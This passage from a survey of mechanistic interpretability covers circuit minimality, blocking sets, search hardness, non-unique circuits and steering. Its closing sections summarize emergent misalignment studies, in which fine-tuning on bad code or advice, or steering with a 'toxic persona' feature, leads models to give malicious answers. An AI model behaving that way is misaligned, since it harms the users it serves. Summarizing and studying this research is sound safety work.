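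The XOR network is not monotone, because $\{v_1\}$ works and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ does not. Monotonicity can also fail for real circuits. The simpler IOI circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit that contains it missed by 0.46. With a tolerance of 0.2, adding the extra heads turns a sufficient set into an insufficient one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns a labeling task from examples in its prompt. On one kind of label, a circuit of 189 heads running alone under resample ablation has a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. If the test were a margin of at least 0.8, the circuit would pass and the whole network would fail. The paper describes larger groups of heads rather than a minimal set.

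Weaker kinds of minimality don't need monotonicity. Repeating the greedy passes until no single component can be removed without breaking the behavior always gives a locally minimal set. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes at most about 10,000 tests, compared with 144 for a single pass. Finding a quasi-minimal set takes only about eight tests. The method puts the components in order and uses binary search to find a point where removing the first k components preserves the behavior but removing the next one as well breaks it. The definition requires only one such component, so the others in the set may all be superfluous.

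Hadad and colleagues also prove that a strict enough test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are added. The test requires the circuit to match the model on a whole region of inputs, whatever values the outside components take on a region at least as large. An added component takes its proper value, which is one of the values under which the smaller circuit already had to match the model. The proof also requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs could occur on a single input. This is a severe condition for a network with several layers, because each layer's activations determine the next layer's, so activations from two inputs usually cannot occur together. For such networks the guarantee is best treated as an idealization.

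### Blocking sets

Ablating a set of components is the same experiment as keeping only the others, so every test of whether a set is necessary also tests whether the rest of the network is sufficient. Hadad and colleagues turn this into an exact relation between necessity and sufficiency.

A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one member of every sufficient set. If the test is monotone, blocking sets are straightforward to find because they are exactly the groups whose ablation breaks the full network.

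A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Under monotonicity, a set of components is sufficient if and only if it hits every blocking set. If a set $C$ misses a blocking set $B$, then $C$ is contained in what remains after ablating $B$. That remainder is insufficient, so by monotonicity $C$ is too. Conversely, if $C$ is insufficient, the components outside $C$ form a blocking set, because ablating them leaves only $C$, and $C$ misses that set. Likewise, a set is blocking if and only if it hits every sufficient set.

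The OR and AND networks from earlier make this concrete, along with the network in which $A'$ is a backup for $A$.

| Network | Subset-minimal sufficient sets | Subset-minimal blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A AND B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| (A OR A′) AND B | {A, B}, {A′, B} | {B}, {A, A′} |

Each column determines the other. In the OR row, the only set that hits both {A} and {B} is {A, B}. In the AND row, either A or B alone is enough to hit {A, B}. In the last row, the smallest sets that hit both {B} and {A, A′} are {A, B} and {A′, B}.

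Under monotonicity, sufficiency and necessity describe the same structure when applied to sets, so a full list of sufficient sets contains all the information in a full list of blocking sets. The two meanings of "necessary" also coincide, because a single component whose ablation breaks the network is a blocking set of one, and every sufficient set must contain it.

Ablating components one at a time finds only the blocking sets with one member. In the last row, it finds B but misses that the network also needs A or A′. The individually necessary components form a sufficient set only when the network has just one subset-minimal sufficient set. For a system's inputs, as opposed to its components, Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that there is always just one such set if every combination of input values can occur.

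The relation does not hold without monotonicity. In the XOR network, ablating any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the output. A set that hits all five single-node groups must contain all five nodes, but the smallest sufficient set has one node.

Hadad and colleagues use the relation to search for cardinally minimal circuits. Their algorithm ablates small groups of components, records which ablations break the behavior, and uses a solver to find the smallest set that contains at least one component from each of those groups. Every sufficient circuit must also contain one from each group, so the set's size is a lower bound even if the set itself is not sufficient. The algorithm then tests the set, and if it is sufficient, no smaller circuit exists. In the example with a backup, single ablations find only {B}, and B alone fails the test. Ablating pairs adds {A, A′}, and the solver's next set, such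 as {A, B}, passes.

They tried this on a 34-neuron network that recognizes handwritten digits, ablating groups of up to three neurons for each of 50 images. No circuit from the other searches was smaller than the bound. In some runs greedy pruning had already found a circuit as small as the bound, and in some the hitting set itself passed the test. These results suggest the tests were close to monotone in practice. The claim that a circuit is the smallest still depends on monotonicity, which this network is unlikely to satisfy exactly.

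### How hard the search is

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. It studies multilayer perceptrons at the level of single neurons and requires a circuit to reproduce the model's output exactly. For each kind of circuit, the problem is to decide whether one with at most $k$ neurons exists.

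| What to find, using at most $k$ neurons | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Necessary circuit: shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation: removing the neurons changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: inserting the neurons' activations from another input produces that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |

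They use "necessary circuit" to mean a blocking set. "NP-hard" means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, assuming the standard conjecture that P differs from NP. A problem is "NP-complete" if it is NP-hard and a proposed answer is easy to check. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for all inputs belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$), because even checking a proposed circuit means considering every input. Researchers can translate NP-complete queries into logic problems for which good solvers exist, but they can't do this for sufficiency on all inputs unless a further conjecture is false.

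The proof for sufficient circuits turns a standard NP-hard problem, finding $k$ people who all know one another, into a neural network. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair neuron fires only if the neurons for both people fire. The output neuron fires if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons fire, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people. A circuit with only $k$ person neurons can reach that number only if those people all know one another. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore solve the NP-hard problem quickly.

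The same network shows why finding a cardinally minimal circuit is harder than finding a subset-minimal one. Take $k = 3$, so that the output needs three active pair neurons. If three people all know one another, three person neurons are enough, and the circuit has eight neurons including the input and output. Three separate pairs of acquaintances also work, but they need six person neurons, which brings the total to 11. The 11-neuron circuit is subset-minimal because removing anything from it stops the output. Adding neurons to a circuit in this network never stops the output, so the test is monotone and greedy pruning quickly finds a subset-minimal circuit. To find a cardinally minimal one, we must also determine whether a smaller circuit exists elsewhere in the network.

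The problem is hard even for shallow networks, since this one has only four layers. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, for all four kinds of circuit, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses. These limits on approximation do not by themselves rule out cruder guarantees, such as never exceeding ten times the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally be wrong or slow.

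Some queries are tractable. For a given input, a fast algorithm can always find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, together with a neuron whose removal breaks it. The same holds for quasi-minimal patching. A researcher can also check whether a behavior survives the ablation of any few members of a chosen set, and the computation required grows rapidly only with the size of that set. For the eight backup heads in IOI, the researcher would test at most 256 combinations. Their analysis leaves open whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit, with no limit on its size.

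These worst-case results rule out a method guaranteed to be both fast and correct on every network, but they don't show that the problem is hard for any particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes the search easier. For example, sufficient circuits would be common in a highly redundant network, so a search could easily find one, but the researcher would then have many competing explanations.

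They think the evidence so far points against such luck, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or contain superfluous parts. They say methods that prune one component at a time are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but should not be expected to do better. This is a reasonable warning about what pruning can guarantee, but it is less certain that it explains the failures, since the choice of ablation and scoring rule can produce poor circuits even when the search works perfectly.

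### Exact and approximate searches in language models

Hardness matters less when there are few components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts. They patched each subset's activations from one prompt into a run on the other and measured how often this made the model give the first prompt's answer. The smallest subset to meet their threshold had three heads. No single head or pair among all 144 heads in the model met it, so three is the minimum for this test.

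This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, because He and colleagues tested whether heads are sufficient to restore an answer, not whether they are sufficient in isolation.

A minimum size also depends on the threshold. If the best three-head set succeeds only slightly more often than the threshold requires, a small measurement error can change the reported minimum from three to four. He and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed to establish that some set of at most $k$ components is sufficient grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed. A reported minimum is therefore more convincing if it comes with the success rates of the best sets at that size and one size below.

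Larger searches rely on shortcuts. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for minimal sets of attention heads in Gemma-9B that let a simple classifier, reading the model's last layer, tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones or correct sums from incorrect ones. They consider an exact search likely to be intractable, so their method first ablates blocks of five neighboring layers to find the layers that matter most. It then draws random groups of heads from those layers and discards the worst group if its score is too low.

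Chowdhary and colleagues look for the smallest set $H$ such that restoring any $K$ of its heads, while everything outside $H$ keeps running, recovers a quarter of the performance gap between a damaged baseline and the full model. Taken literally, any set of exactly $K$ heads meets this definition, because restoring all $K$ restores the full model. The definition also needs to require that the model does badly without $H$. Chowdhary and colleagues list this as a property of their circuits but leave it out of the formula. Even with this condition, a head outside $H$ may be essential, because their test never ablates heads outside $H$ individually.

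### Circuits with a guarantee

A search can also go wrong by testing sufficiency on too few inputs. Hadad and colleagues addressed this with neural network verification, which uses software to prove that a property holds throughout a continuous region of inputs. They joined the full model and the candidate circuit into one network, fed both the same image, and used the verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance for every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a test image.

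They ran greedy pruning in two ways on four small vision networks. One version checked each removal on three sample images. The other accepted a removal only if the verifier proved that the circuit still matched the model throughout the region around those images. The components were neurons in the digit network. In the other three networks, they were convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image.

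| Task | Circuits that held over the region, sampled | Circuits that held over the region, verified | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, sampled | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
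| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The 100% follows from the method, since the search accepts only circuits that have passed verification. The informative results are the low figures for sampling and the fact that slightly larger circuits were enough to raise them. A circuit that matches the model on three images can stop matching it when the pixels change by a barely visible amount.

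The increase in circuit size stays small only for small input regions. When Hadad and colleagues let the digit network's input pixels vary by 0.05 instead of the main experiment's 0.01, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. Circuits that large explain little about the network. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. When a circuit only had to preserve half of the right digit's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held, and the verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

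In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues found circuits by zero or mean ablation, then let the components outside each circuit take any activations they would have on images close to the test image. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits still matched the model. Verified circuits again matched in every case and were about the same size.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the outside components have almost their normal activations on an almost identical image, so the test removes little of what they contribute. On the digit network, the verified circuits shrank from 17.0 neurons to 11.3 when the researchers halved the permitted variation in the pixels. With no variation, the test would ablate nothing and an empty circuit would pass. The search for the smallest circuits, which combined both guarantees, did return an empty circuit in one run, and Hadad and colleagues excluded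 it. A circuit proven sufficient under small changes to the rest of the network can therefore still fail when a researcher removes the rest.

The method takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks for now. The largest of the four had 72 filters, and verifying one of its circuits took about 50 minutes on average. Verifiers still don't work well on transformers, so no one has yet found circuits with this kind of guarantee in language models.

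## Why do circuit searches return different circuits?

Two searches on the same network and task can return different circuits that score equally well. One cause is redundancy. When two parts are interchangeable, a search that rewards small, faithful circuits keeps only one of them, and different searches may keep different ones.

### How a search picks a branch

Suppose a component combines two inputs, $A_3$ and $A_4$, with OR. ACDC is a greedy pruning search that tests each connection by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If ACDC tests $A_3$ first, the output doesn't change, because $A_4$ still supplies the signal, so ACDC removes $A_3$. When it then tests $A_4$, no other input can supply the signal, so it keeps $A_4$. If it had tested $A_4$ first, it would have kept $A_3$ instead.

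Edge Pruning also keeps only one of the OR inputs. It gives every connection an adjustable weight and trains all the weights together to keep the circuit small and faithful. Chen and colleagues found that the starting values of these weights determine which OR input survives. A third method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others stay intact. Neither $A_3$ nor $A_4$ then seems to matter, so EAP misses both.

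The number of equally good circuits doubles with every redundant pair. A network that needs ten particular connections plus one from each of ten pairs has 1,024 smallest faithful circuits, each with 20 connections. Two searches that choose at random within each pair will share about 15 connections out of the 25 or so that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 0.6. (Overlap here always means the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits.)

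### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues illustrate the conflict between small size and completeness with a toy network:

$$B_1 = A_1 \text{ AND } A_2, \qquad B_2 = A_3 \text{ OR } A_4, \qquad C = B_1 + B_2$$

The last step is an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately. With every $A$ active, the output $C$ is 2.

| Proposed circuit | Output of the circuit alone (ideal 2) | Output after removing the circuit (ideal 0) |
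|---|---|---|
| $\{A_1, A_2, A_3\}$ | 2 | 1 |
| $\{A_1, A_3, A_4\}$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\{A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4\}$ | 2 | 0 |

The first row is a smallest faithful circuit, and the second is a smallest complete circuit, in the removal sense of completeness. Only the full set is both faithful and complete. In general, a smallest faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates and only one input to each OR gate. A smallest complete circuit contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates and only one input to each AND gate. The proof assumes that each gate feeds the output directly.

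Noising finds all the AND inputs and denoising finds all the OR inputs, so Chen and colleagues run each search both ways and compare the resulting circuits. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

By their own analysis, this rule works cleanly only for EAP. On the toy network, ACDC could return $\{A_1, A_2, A_4\}$ by noising and $\{A_2, A_3, A_4\}$ by denoising, because each direction also keeps one input of the gate it can't fully recover. The rule would then label $A_2$ and $A_4$ as ADDER because they are in both circuits, although neither feeds an ADDER gate.

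The sizes of the two circuits also affect the labels. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. Because the labels were most consistent when the sizes were about equal, the researchers matched the sizes from then on. But two circuits of equal size always have the same number of connections outside their overlap, so exact matching makes the numbers of AND and OR connections equal, whatever the network contains.

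The gate labels still reflected real structure in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. OR gates also mostly joined heads that have the same function in Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

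### What the combined search improved

Chen and colleagues then combined noising and denoising in a single search. Their version of ACDC, for example, keeps or removes a connection based on the sum of its effects under noising and denoising. They tested combined versions of ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and following "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself".

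At sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gain was largest for EAP. Faithfulness stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as the theory predicts, but improved for EAP, which had been missing both inputs of each OR gate.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the combined search lowered the average count by 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. These reductions are small, since two such circuits can differ on up to 2,000 connections. Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, so it is unclear how much of the variation OR gates caused.

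They concede that equal faithfulness makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. But faithfulness is the wrong test of this, because the extra OR inputs matter only when someone damages or edits the network.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a tiny network can have thousands of explanations that fit it perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors.

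They next looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The neuron is an OR gate if everything above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also started from known algorithms and looked for them in the network. They took two ways of computing XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match counted only if swapping those neurons' activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

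Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of serious competing explanations, because they include circuits that consist of a smaller working circuit plus unneeded parts, and many of the interpretations differ only in where the cutoff is. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

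### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Language models also have very different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, which is close to chance. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt when the researchers zeroed all other connections. They then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank as they found more circuits. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and the search still found other good circuits after they ruled out any one of the three.

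Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that backup heads can't explain the different circuits, because backup heads respond to damage, whereas these circuits coexist in normal operation. But the experiment shows only that each circuit can do the task when everything else is off. It doesn't establish whether the intact model uses both.

Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. This also suggests that the circuits are not independent routes, since removing one would then have left the other working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both, or the connections outside both circuits interfere with the one that remains.

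### Search noise or different mechanisms?

Two searches that use different methods or prompts may return different circuits because the network computes the answer differently or only because the searches made different choices. The method alone can have a large effect. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring components by their estimated effects, EAP-IG (a refinement of EAP) and relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

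Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) varied how common the words in the prompts were, keeping the method and task the same. The model saw five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands and added a control that drew on all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

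In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on new prompts rather than from circuits specializing in different bands. The average overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band. Circuits found on one set of prompts also did about as well on other sets from the same band, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original.

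To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one condition. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others. They also ran the procedure on six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components.

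| | Frequency bands, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Share of the gain that carried over to other conditions | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The second column makes the first more convincing because it shows that the procedure can detect separate mechanisms. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with at least 94% of the gain carrying over. "One mechanism" is still a little strong, because in the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the circuits are not fully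 interchangeable.

Their results also show how to combine circuits from several searches. Keeping only the connections found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Keeping those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of that accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was unstable.

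OR gates would produce this pattern. If some searches keep $A_3$ and others keep $A_4$, the intersection of their circuits contains neither and loses the signal. But if five searches each keep one of the two, at least three must keep the same one, so a majority vote retains it. The resulting circuit is stable and faithful but may still omit the other branch.

### When the inputs do matter

Changing the structure of the prompts can have a larger effect than changing the words. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested whether it stayed faithful on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

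In one task, the prompt listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name the object in a given box. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object listed. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way failure is weaker evidence, because a harder variant may use the same mechanism plus a few more connections. Rai and colleagues counted a loss of faithfulness as a failure if it was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. They did not allow for variation between repeated searches, so some borderline failures may be search noise, though a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is unlikely to be.

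A single faithful circuit can also contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

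To address this, they group prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then search for a circuit in every group. This mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. For four of the seven, the groups' circuits were also clearly faithful to different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method finds only the clearest differences.

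Wu and colleagues separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new wording. They reduced the first by changing how EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the way. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

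Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $g^k$ is the gradient of the task score with respect to it. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1.8 in the first of two steps and to 2 in the second. The score rises one for one with the activation up to 1.8 and then stays flat, so the true effect is 1.8. EAP-IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, while CEAP gives 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. When each method was run on different samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

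Prompt wording still affected the circuits found with better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and they overlapped heavily within each group but almost not at all between groups. Random choices by the search would not produce such a clean split, so the templates must affect which connections matter. It is less certain that the model uses a different algorithm for each group, because the comparison measured overlap and did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with low overlap can function similarly.

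Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tried models trained so that most of their weights are zero, hoping that these would use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did the circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same components for more purposes.

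The two sets of results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the structure of the prompts, while Rai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed wording, positions or the number of items. A model can copy rare and common words in the same way but handle a question about the first box differently from one about the eighth.

### Does it matter that a circuit is not unique?

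One response is that a circuit doesn't explain anything if thousands of others would have fit equally well. Saying "the model uses these connections" implies that the model doesn't use the alternatives, which the test did not show. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

The opposite, pragmatic response is that if a circuit predicts the model's behavior and lets people change it, the existence of other such circuits is harmless. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

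The comparison does not fit redundant circuits well, because they imply different results for the same intervention. In the toy network, the circuit $\{A_1, A_2, A_3\}$ implies that ablating $A_3$ will lower the output from 2 to 1, while $\{A_1, A_2, A_4\}$ implies that it will change nothing. The second circuit is correct about $A_3$, but it wrongly implies that ablating $A_4$ will lower the output to 1. Only the circuit with all four inputs gives the correct result for both ablations.

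The pragmatic response therefore works for predicting an undamaged model's behavior on prompts like those used in the search, but not for controlling the model. Switching off $B_2$ requires ablating both $A_3$ and $A_4$, and a smallest faithful circuit includes only one of them. Control can also fail when the prompt changes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs made the model favor singular verbs in another.

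A circuit can explain something without being unique. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random circuits of the same size, so a faithful circuit excludes most alternatives. Claims that are true of every faithful circuit also remain valid. In the toy network, for example, every faithful circuit contains $A_1$, $A_2$ and at least one of $A_3$ and $A_4$.

In real models, different circuits may share a set of roles rather than a list of connections. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits for different frequency bands had little more than a third of their connections in common. But the shared part included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the word the model had to copy.

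## Can adding a feature produce a behavior through a route the network does not normally use?

An intervention can produce a behavior through a route that no ordinary prompt activates. The part the researcher changed then passes the sufficiency test, even though the network does not use it for the task. The risk is greatest when researchers add a direction to the activations, because they can choose both the direction and how much of it to add.

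### Steering and patching

Steering means adding a fixed direction to a network's activations while it runs. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ a vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ the strength, then

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

Patching along the same direction copies the value from another prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $v \cdot h$ is the activation's coordinate along $v$. Like denoising, both methods can test whether a direction is sufficient to restore a behavior.

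The source prompt determines how far patching moves the activation, whereas the experimenter chooses how far steering moves it. Suppose the coordinate along $v$ lies between −2 and 2 on all ordinary prompts. Patching always leaves it in that range, but steering with a strength of 6 moves it to between 4 and 8. If the behavior then appears, the experiment shows that later layers can respond to values of that size, though they may never receive such values in normal use.

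### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes vectors that make a model perform a task without instructions or examples. The researchers started with prompts that demonstrate a task, such as a list of words and their opposites followed by a new word, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they took the ten heads with the largest effects and summed their average outputs for each task to get that task's function vector.

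Adding the vector to a prompt that contained only the new word raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of the word 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

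The vector probably triggers a computation that the model already has. Its size comes from the heads' ordinary outputs, and adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to do further work to produce the answer. Still, the test that selected the heads also measured whether they were sufficient to restore the behavior. To show that examples in a prompt normally work through this vector, researchers need to remove it from a prompt that has examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the method to the understanding of negated sentences.

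### Persona features

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behavior after further training on narrow bad examples. For instance, a model trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations in the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features, then picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they used the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The ten most effective features made the original model misaligned when added and reduced misalignment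 in the retrained models when subtracted. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Adding a single feature to an aligned model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models the other way reduced their rates of misaligned answers almost to normal.

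The toxic persona feature was also more active in every version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on synthetic bad advice or code. Adding the feature to the original model made the bad advice easier to predict, so training on that advice should tend to strengthen the feature. But steering with it led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, and steering with any single feature did not reproduce the mix of misbehavior seen in any retrained model. The retrained models therefore probably rely on several features at once.

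Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared adding and removing similar directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any bad training, Nadaf gave the model the same answers attributed to either a reckless speaker or a cautious one, and extracted the directions from the difference in activations. Adding these directions at increasing strengths gave misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment.

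A model retrained on narrow bad advice was misaligned in 27.7% of its answers to the same questions, so steering could produce more misalignment than the training it was meant to explain. Removing the directions while the retrained model was answering eliminated only 36% of its misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The rest may arise through other routes, or the removal may have been too weak. Removing the directions throughout training prevented misalignment completely, whereas removing random directions did not. But removing the original directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so this result is weaker evidence that they are specific to the broad change.

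### When steering moves the answer the wrong way

Steering can increase a behavior on average but reduce it on many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Their steering vector was the average activation for answers that showed a behavior minus the average for answers that did not. It increased the model's preference for the intended answers on average, but had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

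Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. When they didn't, the behavior may have no single direction, and averaging the differences gives a vector that fits few of the questions. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same questions using seven prompt formats, and none clearly outperformed the others. Yet vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A vector's success is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

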